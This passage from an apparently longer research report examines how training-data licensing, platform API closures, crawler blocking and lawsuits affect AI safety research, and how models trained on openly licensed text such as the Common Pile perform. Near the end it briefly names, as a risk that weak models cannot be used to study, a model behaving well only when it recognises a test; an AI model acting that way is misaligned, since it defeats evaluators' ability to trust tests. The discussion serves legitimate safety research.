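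The survey is good evidence that many projects stopped, but not of the share of projects that stopped. The coalition recruited through its own members and academic mailing lists, and people whose work had suffered had more reason to answer. An earlier coalition questionnaire listed more than 250 projects that the change would jeopardize. Different people answered the two surveys, so the gap between 250 and 104 does not show that the fears were exaggerated.

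Legal risk, as well as price, deterred researchers. In the September survey, 104 of the 167 respondents worried about legal action over their data or findings. Two months earlier, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had criticised it. According to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete their existing datasets. The review says research on the platform now depends on old datasets, which cannot show whether a method still detects current bots. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for spotting automated accounts, stopped working for lack of data, one of the survey's authors told Columbia Journalism Review.

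Many of the researchers who left X planned to move to Reddit, which was closing its own data at about the same time. Researchers had often relied on Pushshift, an independent archive that let anyone search or download years of Reddit posts. In May 2023 Reddit cut off the archive's access, and Pushshift later reopened only for approved Reddit moderators. *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma* (2024) quotes Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, who justified charging by saying that the company did not need to give its valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. The paper also tested whether Google's search results could replace direct access to Reddit and X, and found that the results gave a biased picture of both sites.

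### What access have researchers regained?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, restored some access. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers use publicly available data, and to give private data to researchers a regulator has vetted. Researchers anywhere in the world can apply, but they must belong to a non-profit institution and study risks to the EU, so an evaluation company or an individual working alone would not qualify. Reddit was not large enough to fall under these rules when Mimizuka and colleagues did their study.

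One study surveyed 180 researchers and then interviewed 19 between October 2024 and February 2025. Most of those who had applied for public data were still waiting or had been refused. Others had not applied, often because they did not know they could. The most common reason for not applying to X was the application process, which researchers described as slow, unclear or too expensive. Some who got access found the data incomplete or the tools unusable. This survey also relied on volunteers, and the law was still new.

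Since then the European Commission has strengthened both parts of the law. Under rules in force since October 2025, researchers who want private data apply to a national regulator, so the platform no longer decides who qualifies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

Researchers who are given access to data can still be missing much of what they want to study. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) used automated accounts to record what an Instagram user would see, then removed posts from accounts with too few followers to meet Meta's past and present thresholds for sharing data with researchers. This eliminated most of the feed. A research discount on training data could have the same flaw if the seller chose which texts to include.

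Mimizuka and colleagues borrow the phrase "independence by permission" for research that a company does not fund but can still prevent. A licensing law would create the same dependence if it let each publisher decide who counts as a researcher. Publishers would have little reason to answer requests quickly, even though they have less reason than a platform to fear the findings. A safety study would usually examine the model, not the newspaper that supplied its text.

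### Text-mining licences for universities

In 2014 Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, began to let researchers at subscribing universities download its articles in bulk for text mining at no extra charge. Researchers had to accept a separate agreement and use Elsevier's own interface, which at first allowed 10,000 articles a week. They could publish results only for non-commercial use, and could quote no more than 200 characters at a time from an article.

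Other suppliers keep the text on their own computers. ProQuest, which sells newspaper archives and dissertations to libraries, offers universities TDM Studio, where researchers can analyze the texts and export their results, but not the full texts.

Such terms work well for counting how often a drug appears beside a side effect, because the result is a table, but badly for training a model that others can check. A laboratory could not publish a training set in pieces of 200 characters, and a second university would need its own subscription to repeat the experiment. At 10,000 articles a week, a million articles would take nearly two years to collect. If the text has to stay on the supplier's computers, the laboratory can train only if the supplier provides the chips and allows the laboratory to take the finished weights. Handke and colleagues conclude in their 2021 article that the market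 for academic data-mining licences has failed, even though some publishers offer them.

### Which findings apply to AI safety research?

Newcomers who train models or inspect training data would probably be affected in the same way, because they would have to pay for text, or at least clear the rights, before they had any result to show a funder. But the 30% and two-thirds figures for satellite images and mice can't be used to estimate how much a training licence would reduce the number of safety papers.

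Researchers who only query a model or study its weights can continue their work if its training text becomes expensive. But the model's developer can still raise prices or withdraw access, as Twitter did, whether or not licensing costs are the reason.

Researchers who do need text can often choose which text to use. Studies of how rumours spread on Twitter needed tweets, preferably recent ones. An experiment on how a small model picks up a harmful behaviour needs a few billion words of varied writing, and a five-year-old collection may work as well as a new one. The Twitter survey therefore probably overstates how many such experiments a licensing rule would stop. It is a better guide to studies that depend on particular works, such as those tracing a commercial model's answer to the article it memorised.

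How much a data price matters also depends on what else the research requires. Biasi and Moser found that cheaper books raised citations much more in mathematics, which needs little besides pen and paper, than in chemistry, which needs laboratories. Training a large model resembles chemistry, because few groups could pay for the computing even if the text were free. Small experiments are closer to mathematics. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes roughly two days on a single high-end chip, but the text would cost about $500,000 a year at Reddit's average price, so who could do that experiment would depend on who could pay for the licence.

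The book and mouse cases also show that a licence does not have to shut researchers out. American publishers still charged for the German books, and the mice still came with a contract, but the terms were standard and an owner could not refuse an individual researcher. This is an argument for statutory or collective licences over separate negotiations, at least for obtaining text.

Sharing training data is harder. DuPont could give universities mice for free and still charge companies, because a repository controlled who received the animals. Anyone can download a training set posted online, so the owners of the text have a reason to refuse researchers the right to share it. That same right made Landsat images much cheaper to use.

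## Can outsiders still obtain and share the data needed to replicate a model?

Outsiders can still collect enough text to train a model, but it is getting harder for them to obtain the same text an earlier group used. This hinders open replication, which means rebuilding a model or training result from data and code that others can also get. Most of the difficulty arose while US law had no specific rule requiring a licence for training, so such a rule can't be the main cause, although it could ease the problem or make it worse.

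### What a second group needs

Suppose a laboratory trains a small model and finds that it gives dangerous advice. The laboratory removes 5,000 documents from the training data, trains again, and the advice stops. To check this result, a second laboratory needs the same documents or a close substitute. If it uses different text and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first experiment was wrong or the new text caused the difference.

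Replicating a model also requires the filtering steps, because two groups can start from the same web archive and end up with very different datasets. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) estimates that news makes up about 12% of the text in C4 but 23% of Dolma, although both come from Common Crawl. The order of the training data matters too. A model adjusts its weights after each batch of text, so the same documents in another order produce somewhat different weights. This matters most to researchers who study when a behaviour appears during training.

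A laboratory that trains a model can publish its filtering code and training order, because it created them, but other people own the documents. If the first laboratory's licence covers only training, a second laboratory that wants to replicate the model has to get the documents from the same owners, who may refuse, charge more or no longer have the same version. The first laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of each document, which would show whether the second laboratory's copy matches, but a fingerprint can't replace a missing document.

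Researchers may not need the right to share a dataset if everyone can download it from one stable source. Harvard's Institutional Books dataset contains almost one million books whose copyright has expired. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) reports that users must give their contact details and accept terms that forbid commercial use and redistribution. A second university can repeat an experiment by registering for its own copy, but only while Harvard keeps the same version available. A company that evaluates models for paying clients could not use the dataset for that work.

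Baack and colleagues sort public datasets by what they allow other people to do:

| Dataset | Can others rebuild something very similar? | Can others download it? | May others reuse and share every text in it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4, as Google first released it | Yes | No | No |
| The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb | Yes | Yes | No |
| Common Pile, Common Corpus | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Much open research has relied on datasets like the Pile and Dolma, which remain available only as long as no rights holder objects.

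### What happened to the Pile

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, released the Pile at the end of 2020. It held about 800 gigabytes of text, including medical papers from PubMed, answers from Stack Exchange, computer code, web pages and books. EleutherAI's post *The Common Pile v0.1* describes the Pile as by far the largest pretraining dataset whose creators had released it at the time. In 2021 the group used it to train GPT-Neo, which it calls the first large language model trained on data that the creators had made public.

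Other developers adopted the Pile as a common standard. If two groups train different kinds of model on the same text, a difference in the results can't be due to the text. RWKV and Mamba are alternatives to the design behind most language models, and their developers compared them with other models in this way.

About an eighth of the Pile came from Books3, a collection of pirated books. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the website that hosted Books3 to remove it. According to Open Future, pressure from rights holders also forced the Pile offline, although most of its text came from other sources.

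The models trained on the Pile are still available, so researchers can examine their weights. But they need the original text to retrain GPT-Neo without certain documents, trace a memorised passage to its source, or compare a new design fairly with RWKV and Mamba. A newcomer now has to find an unofficial copy or use a version without Books3. Downloading an unofficial copy carries the legal risk that the Anthropic ruling made clear. Leaving out Books3 removes many of the longest documents, so a model trained on the rest may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the experiment.

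The takedown is weak evidence about licensing rules, because none of the regimes under discussion would let a research group distribute pirated books. It does show that one unlawful part can make a whole dataset hard to keep online, which is why EleutherAI's replacement, the Common Pile, contains only openly licensed and public-domain text.

### How much of the web refuses crawlers?

A group that can't get an old dataset can collect a new one, but many websites now refuse the crawlers it would use. Longpre and colleagues documented the start of this change for the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data. They took the 2,000 web domains that supplied the most text to each of three datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, which came to about 3,950 domains after removing overlaps. They added 10,000 domains chosen at random from those that appear in all three datasets.

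For these roughly 14,000 domains, they used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to recover monthly copies of robots.txt files and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted text as restricted by robots.txt if the file blocked at least one AI developer's or web archive's crawler from the entire site.

In the year to April 2024, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of all text in the three datasets and at least 25% of the text from the most important domains. Among those domains, the restricted share of news text rose from 3% to nearly 45%. The same audit found that terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

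These figures describe the websites' rules in 2024. The datasets' makers had already collected the text, so a researcher with a copy of C4 could keep using it, but one who collected the same pages again and obeyed the new rules would get only some of them. The totals also overstate the effect on any single crawler, because a site that blocked only OpenAI's crawler counted as restricted.

Two surveys cover more recent rules. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites. *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (AnswerIndex, 2026) covers the top 10,000 sites, of which 6,368 had a readable robots.txt file.

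| Measurement | Shuts out Common Crawl | Shuts out OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, April 2024, share of text from C4's largest domains | 13.3% | 25.9% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, September 2025, share of the top million sites | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| AnswerIndex, November 2026, share of top sites with a readable file | 17.8% | 16.8% |

Longpre and colleagues measured text, while the later surveys counted sites, and popular sites disallow crawlers more often than obscure ones, so the rows don't form a trend. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) shows a clearer trend because it followed reputable news sites over time. The share that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025.

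Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured how this could affect research data. FineWeb-Edu is a public dataset of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl. More than 20% of its text collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, barred Common Crawl from those same pages. The share of text from news outlets rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is filtered, to 0.26% in the 2025 release.

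However, they found no general fall in quality. The share of FineWeb good enough for the educational dataset averaged 8.3% before 2022 and 9.7% afterwards. An outsider can therefore still gather plenty of useful text. The loss is greater for someone who needs particular sources or has to collect the same pages twice.

### Blocking by default

Many crawlers ignore robots.txt. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a report that 30% of web scrapes broke the instructions in these files. Researchers who obey them therefore lose pages that less careful companies still collect.

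A block by the network that delivers a site's pages is harder to get past. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began asking the owner of every new domain whether to allow AI crawlers, and more than a million customers had already chosen to block them (Cloudflare, 2025). A year later, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September 2026 new domains would by default block training crawlers on pages with advertisements.

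On that date Cloudflare also changed how site owners can refuse training. Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler for both search and training, so a site that blocked one of these crawlers would also disappear from that company's search results. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that under a new setting, these crawlers still receive the pages with an instruction not to train on them, while Cloudflare blocks all other training crawlers. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. On sites that use the new setting, Google is trusted not to train on the pages it receives, but an open research project can't collect those pages if Cloudflare classes its crawler as a training crawler.

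Lee and Becker list eleven kinds of crawler behaviour, from search to checking advertisements, and none is research or archiving. A site's owner may not have intended to exclude researchers. Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, warns that a content delivery network may block Common Crawl without telling the owner.

Such blocks also affect researchers who aren't collecting training data. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) visited 10,000 websites with four browser set-ups like those researchers use to study the web. Between 7% and 15% of the sites blocked them, mostly because software had identified the visitor as automated. Blocking depended on a site's network provider, not its popularity, so researchers can't correct for the missing pages by sampling both popular and less popular sites. Of the web measurement papers the study reviewed, 83% did not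 report how many pages they had lost this way.

### Web archives under pressure

Most small groups use Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves, and more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite it. In a June 2026 letter, Digital Content Next, a trade body for large US publishers, told Common Crawl to stop collecting its members' protected articles and to remove those it already held. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reports that the trade body also questioned whether Common Crawl was honouring earlier requests. Common Crawl's public list of opt-outs includes a single entry covering more than 900 news sites.

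Deleting pages from existing web archives harms replication more than refusing to add new ones. Google's code for rebuilding the C4 dataset uses Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. If Common Crawl removes articles from that snapshot, the same code will produce a different dataset. Common Crawl could publish a record of what it removes, so that researchers would at least know how their version differs from the original.

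The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves copies of websites, is losing access as well. More than 340 US local news sites now limit its crawlers, as *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* already did (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the archive, but none has confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this has happened. Longpre and colleagues could measure the new restrictions only because the archive's Wayback Machine had kept old versions of the websites. Their audit will be harder to repeat if more sites refuse the archive.

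### Did lawsuits make developers more secretive?

Outsiders can't even start to replicate a commercial model if the developer doesn't disclose what it trained on. In a post, EleutherAI blames copyright lawsuits for much of this secrecy, arguing that they "have not meaningfully changed data sourcing practices" but "have drastically decreased the transparency companies engage in". It compares models from 2020 to 2022, whose developers often described their data in detail, with models released since. It also says researchers at some companies told it that lawsuits had stopped them from publishing their work on data.

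Meta's behaviour fits this account. Its 2023 paper on the first Llama model named Books3 as a source, and the authors who later sued Meta cited the paper in their complaint. The Llama 2 paper, released that July, described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. But it came out less than two weeks after the complaint, so Meta may have chosen this wording before the authors sued.

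The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best regular measure of disclosure, scores large developers out of 100. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. The average fell in 2025 partly because that edition changed the questions and made several of them harder. In 2024, companies mostly revealed more about computing, human labour and usage rules, so that year's rise does not contradict EleutherAI. Training data was one of the least transparent subjects in all three editions, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

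The index therefore supports EleutherAI's description of the secrecy, but it can't confirm the cause. It began in October 2023, after most of the change that EleutherAI describes. Scores also differ widely between companies that face the same US courts, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, although they are probably less exposed to US lawsuits. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's score mostly reflects how much it prioritizes transparency. Baack and colleagues, whose lead authors include people from EleutherAI, more cautiously describe the lawsuits as one of several reasons for secrecy.

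The claim about data sourcing is harder to test, because outsiders can't check practices that companies keep secret. Public evidence suggests the claim was too strong. Since 2023, developers have signed dozens of licensing deals, and Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books. Some developers now obtain part of their data differently, though the lawsuits may not have caused these changes.

Rights holders reply that secrecy is the developers' own choice. BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight* reports that Music Publishers Canada wants the government to require companies to disclose their training data. Cohere, Google and Microsoft told the Canadian government that they should not have to do this, because their datasets are too large and change too often. Macpherson and Tumadóttir write that AI companies also cite trade secrets and free speech against disclosure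 laws. None of these arguments depends on the risk of being sued, so the companies would probably keep some secrets even if every lawsuit ended.

The music publishers' case for disclosure also gives developers a reason to resist it. Their chief executive, Margaret McGuffin, told BetaKit that disclosure would help compel companies to negotiate or face litigation. Developers can therefore avoid some of the risk of being sued by hiding their sources. An open research project can't do this, because it exists to publish its data. Baack and colleagues note that many such projects consist of volunteers with no legal entity behind them, so individual contributors may be personally liable.

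### Would a clear licensing rule help?

Researchers can lose access to data because the law requires permission, because they or a developer fear a lawsuit, or because a website blocks their crawler. A licensing rule would affect each of these causes differently.

A rule that required permission for training would add an obstacle in countries where researchers can now rely on fair use or a copyright exception. A statutory licence would make permission easy to get, but replication would also require the law to let researchers share the data with people who want to check their work.

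Clear rules could reduce the fear of lawsuits. If the law allowed training, or set a fee for it, a developer that had complied could name its sources without admitting to infringement. A strict opt-in rule would make disclosure riskier for anyone who had trained on unlicensed text, unless the rule also settled claims over past copying. Under either rule, competition and confidential licence contracts would still give companies reasons for secrecy.

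The effect on blocking is the hardest to predict. Publishers sure of being paid might have less reason to shut out archives. But an opt-out law encourages sites to refuse crawlers, because that is how they reserve their rights. Sites can do so quickly. Longpre and colleagues found that restrictions rose sharply soon after OpenAI and Google introduced crawler names that sites could block in 2023. Publishers that sell their archives would also want to keep out anyone who could give the text away.

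Websites can still block researchers who have a legal right to copy their pages. The EU's research exception lets universities mine pages whose owners have opted out, but according to heise's *Fighting AI training*, European media are among those that block the Wayback Machine. A university could ask each site to let its crawler in, but asking millions of sites would involve much of the work that the exception was meant to save.

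## How good are models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text?

Language models trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text can roughly match models of the same size from 2023, but they are far behind today's frontier models. Nobody has to negotiate a licence for such text, so it would stay available even under a strict opt-in rule. If models trained on it are good enough for safety experiments, a licensing requirement would exclude far fewer researchers than the prices of licensing books and forum posts suggest.

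The best evidence comes from the Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025 to replace the Pile. It contains about 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources. The team used it to train two language models, both called Comma, and compared them with models that other developers had trained on unlicensed text.

### What is in the Common Pile?

EleutherAI accepted a work only if anyone may access, use, change and share it for any purpose, following the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition. Public-domain works qualify, as do works under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which requires users to credit the author, and its share-alike version (CC BY-SA), which also requires adaptations to carry the same licence. Works whose licences forbid commercial use or changes do not qualify. The team also left out text written by language models, because it is unclear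 whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works.

Well over half of the raw collection is computer code. Before training, the team removed duplicates, text in other languages, toxic passages, badly scanned pages and poorly documented code. This left about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

The team then trained a small test model on each of the larger sources to see which were most useful. The biggest sources were often not the best. The team used most of the good sources six times and only a quarter of the patents.

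| Kind of text | Share of raw collection | Share after filtering | Share of Comma's training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 63% | 14% | 13% |
| Patents | 13% | 36% | 4% |
| Research papers and abstracts | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| Wikipedia and other wikis | 7% | 4% | 10% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Everything else, such as books, court decisions and video transcripts | 7% | 19% | 17% |

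### How did the Comma models perform?

Both Comma models have 7 billion parameters. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, which meant using some sources up to 16 times. EleutherAI compared each with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. These were Llama 1, MPT, RPJ-INCITE, StableLM and OpenLLaMA for the first model, and Llama 2, OLMo Twin and DeepSeek LLM for the second. EleutherAI also included Qwen3 8B, a 2025 model trained on 36 trillion tokens, to show what much more training can achieve.

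The scores in the table are percentages, and the rival columns show the best score by any matched model. On the two programming tests, a model succeeds if any of its ten attempts works.

| Benchmark | Comma, 1 trillion | Best rival | Comma, 2 trillion | Best rival | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 52.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 57.2 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 68.4 | 70.5 | 71.8 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
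| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 45.2 | 49.8 | 48.5 | 77.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.7 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | 62.6 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science facts) | 47.0 | 51.2 | 46.2 | 52.0 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (general common sense) | 59.4 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 66.6 | 66.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.8 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 |
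| SIQA (social situations) | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 51.6 | 55.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 36.5 | 27.6 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 94.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 35.5 | 33.9 | 41.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| Average | 54.7 | 54.5 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 71.3 |

The first Comma model narrowly has the highest average among comparable models. The second ranks behind DeepSeek LLM but ahead of Llama 2 and OLMo Twin. Much of this success comes from the two programming tests. Without them, the first model averages 58.9, slightly below four of the five models compared with it, which score between 59.7 and 59.9.

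EleutherAI reports that the first model beat the matched models on more than half of the benchmarks. This is true for the three matched models in EleutherAI's main chart, but when all five are included, the first model leads on five of the eleven benchmarks, because StableLM scores higher on MMLU.

Comma's biggest weakness is HellaSwag, where it trails the best rival by 15 points. EleutherAI cites research showing that scores on this test depend heavily on training with tutorials, personal blogs, and text about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile. Comma also scores lowest of the matched models on PIQA and OpenBookQA.

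### How do other open collections compare?

Researchers compare the collections by training identical models on each one with the same settings. EleutherAI did this with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 28 billion tokens. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues, 2025) used models of the same size trained on 300 billion tokens. The two tests used different benchmarks, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

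| Collection | Size | Average at 28 billion tokens | Average at 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 3 terabytes | 36.2 | Not tested |
| Common Corpus | 7.4 terabytes | 37.6 | 47 (English part) |
| Common Pile, as filtered for Comma | 1.8 terabytes | 40.8 | 50 |
| MixtureVitae | 211 billion tokens | Not tested | 56 |
| Unlicensed web text (FineWeb, then FineWeb-Edu) | Over 1 trillion tokens | 43.7 | 57 |

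KL3M has the strictest legal standard. *The KL3M Data Project* (2025) describes an approach based on "positive legal rights and consent" and offers a selection of about 580 billion tokens ready for training. According to the paper, developers may break a licence by failing to credit authors or by releasing a model under incompatible terms. EleutherAI says that KL3M does not accept share-alike licences, and so consists almost entirely of government documents. Applying the same rule to the Common Pile would remove Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, which together supplied 22% of Comma's training tokens.

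Common Corpus accepts roughly the same licences as the Common Pile but covers more languages, so it has much less English. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists the French Ministry of Culture and Mozilla among the dataset's supporters. EleutherAI criticises the dataset for not keeping full licence records for every document and for using OpenAlex, an index of research papers whose licence information is often wrong.

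Models trained on MixtureVitae come closest to the performance of models trained on unlicensed web text. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May et al., 2025) combines openly licensed text with government websites and a large amount of synthetic text, mostly worked problems and instructions. Its model solved 53% of the problems in a standard school mathematics test, compared with 6% for a model trained on the Common Pile and 2% for one trained on Common Corpus. The synthetic problems and instructions caused most of the improvement. In a shorter experiment, removing them reduced the mathematics score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text reduced it only to 41%.

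MixtureVitae's results on general tests are less impressive. Nezhurina and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MixtureVitae, found that it nearly matched FineWeb-Edu mainly because of two benchmarks where training on instruction and reasoning examples helps. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu led 64 to 59.

MixtureVitae also has a weaker claim to be free of unlicensed material. Its synthetic text comes only from models with permissive licences, but the developers of those models may not have had permission to use their training data. It also includes government websites with no explicit licence, which Nguyen and colleagues justify partly by fair use. A new law that required permission for every work might not allow such a collection. The Common Pile would be safer, although models trained on it are worse at mathematics.

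### What does respecting opt-outs cost?

Apertus is a family of Swiss open models released in 2025. Its training data excludes text from websites that opted out, but is not limited to openly licensed text. The largest model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than any collection of open text could supply. According to *Apertus* (2025), the team removed pages from any website that now blocks popular AI crawlers, even if an archive had collected them before the block. More websites blocked OpenAI's crawler than any other, and English lost more text than other languages.

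Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much such a policy reduces performance. They started with FineWeb-Edu and removed every page whose website blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model on the full dataset and another on the reduced one, using 100 billion tokens for each.

The model that respected opt-outs averaged 42.8 on ten general benchmarks, and the one that did not averaged 42.5. The difference comes from a large gap on one benchmark, WinoGrande, without which the model that respected opt-outs is 0.3 points behind. Either way, the effect is close to zero. Also excluding 1,158 news publishers removed about another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6.

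The researchers did find losses in narrower areas. The model that respected opt-outs was worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting false statements designed to mislead it. Medical knowledge also suffered. For a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, adding back the blocked medical pages during further training raised its score on health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9.

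The overall performance loss is so small partly because other websites republish blocked articles. Fan and colleagues found passages from *The New York Times* in 0.35% of documents in the full dataset and in 0.27% after filtering. The experiment therefore measures the effect of obeying robots.txt rather than the effect of removing the articles entirely. Fan and colleagues caution that this effect might differ in larger models. A strict opt-in rule would also exclude unauthorised copies and the far larger number of pages whose owners have never expressed a preference. The Common Pile results are a better guide to the effect of such a rule.

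### Problems with openly licensed text

Open licences are hard to verify because people often repost someone else's work under a licence they have no right to grant, a problem known as licence laundering. EleutherAI rejected several large sources for this reason. To find openly licensed web pages, it searched for Creative Commons markers, then manually checked the 1,000 websites that supplied the most text. It also hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels to obtain transcripts of openly licensed videos. It warns that some mislabelled works probably remain in its data.

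*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) reports on a new Tamil language model. One of its datasets had a licence that allows commercial use, but the original data behind it was for non-commercial use only. The developers still released the model for any use. They argue that a model is not a copy or adaptation of its training data, but admit that the law is unsettled.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two versions of a model. The researcher kept the full version private because it had been trained on 1,226 articles with restrictive licences or none, and released a second version fine-tuned for the task only on permissively licensed articles. Even the second version started from a model whose training texts the researcher had not checked one by one. Uncertainty about licences can therefore stop researchers from sharing a model even when they can legally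 read every article it was trained on.

Most open licences also require credit. A dataset can provide it by listing the author and licence of each document. Crediting authors when a model answers a question is much harder, because tracing an answer back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem, according to EleutherAI. Most open licences allow use in any medium, including ones not yet invented, but few mention AI, so an author who chose one may not have had AI training in mind.

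The Common Pile has little news or everyday conversation. News supplied less than 0.04% of Comma's training tokens. The collection includes a lot of discussion, but most of it comes from Stack Exchange, GitHub and a chat service for users of the Ubuntu operating system, where people mainly discuss technical problems. About half of the text dates from 2020 or later, and the team finished collecting it in late 2024.

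Open text is scarcer in languages other than English. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) presents the largest openly licensed German collection so far, with about 155 billion tokens from 41 sources. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained from scratch on 3.1 billion words published before 1918. The project released the text, a record of each document's rights and several checkpoints, which is most of what another group would need to repeat the work. However, a model trained only on text published before 1918 is of little use for studying modern risks such as cyberattacks.

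Building a good collection also takes a lot of work, even though the text is free. EleutherAI and its partners spent two years on theirs and consulted legal experts on which licences to accept, and the paper has 27 authors. Other researchers can now download the result without repeating that work, but someone has to keep adding new text. EleutherAI called its release version 0.1 and said it wanted to build larger ones, but the project's download page on Hugging Face, *Common Pile v0.1*, lists no later version.

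### Does data or computing explain the gap?

Training text and computing both affect how well a model performs. In the test by Nezhurina and colleagues, which held computing constant, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 57 and one trained on the Common Pile scored 50. More than tripling the training on FineWeb-Edu raised its score only to 60. For small models, better text can therefore improve results more than a much longer training run.

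EleutherAI argues that unlicensed text produces better models because there is more of it to choose from, not because it is better in itself. FineWeb's makers started with far more pages, so they could discard more of them and keep only the best. If this is right, the gap between models trained on open and unlicensed text should shrink as more people publish under open licences. But an opt-in rule would not close the gap by itself, because it would not increase the supply of open text.

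Differences in computing probably account for much of the larger gap between Comma and recent models. A common estimate of the computing used in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this measure, Qwen3 8B used about 20 times as much as the second Comma model. Its average score is 14 points higher, and it solves more than twice as many HumanEval problems. However, its developers also used different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from computing and how much from data.

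Qwen3 8B is itself a small model, far weaker than today's frontier models, which can complete long software projects with little help. Comma fails most short programming exercises even with ten attempts at each, and its developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

There is too little open text to close this gap just by spending more on chips. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that typical training sets contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. The filtered Common Pile has about 460 billion, near the lower end of that range. A developer would have to repeat it almost 80 times to train a model on as many tokens as Qwen3 8B, and repeating text that often brings diminishing returns. A rule that left only open text available would therefore restrict frontier developers much more than small laboratories.

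Small laboratories are more likely to run out of computing power first. Training the first Comma model would take about two weeks on 100 chips, roughly 700 times as much computing as the two-day, single-chip experiment with 10 billion tokens. A well-funded university group could manage this, but few individuals could.

### Which safety questions can these models answer?

A small model trained on open text works well for retraining experiments and for studying memorisation or when a behaviour first appears during training. An experiment with 10 billion tokens would use about 2% of the filtered Common Pile. The text would cost nothing, and other groups could download the same documents.

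The experiment still needs text on the right subject. The Common Pile contains millions of medical and biological papers, so a group could test whether removing research on dangerous viruses stops a model from learning about them. The collection is less suitable for studying how a model picks up abusive language from ordinary online forums, because it contains few such forums and the team filtered out toxic text before training. The unfiltered version is available, but it comes from the same narrow range of sources.

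Other safety questions require a stronger model. Researchers cannot use Comma to find out whether a model would carry out a long cyberattack, or behave well only when it recognises a test, because Comma lacks the necessary abilities. Its failure to do these things would not be evidence that a frontier model is safe. Researchers have to study those risks by querying frontier models or examining the weights of strong open-weight ones, which usually does not involve copying training text.

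Even when a small model can show the behaviour being studied, the result may change with model size. Nezhurina and colleagues found that MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom of nine datasets for models of 130 million parameters, but was close to FineWeb-Edu for models of 1.7 billion. A researcher who tested only the smallest size would have rejected one of the better datasets. The study measured general ability, but safety results could also change with model size. Researchers can check by training models of several sizes on the same open text, up to the largest they can afford.

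## What would interpretability researchers lose?

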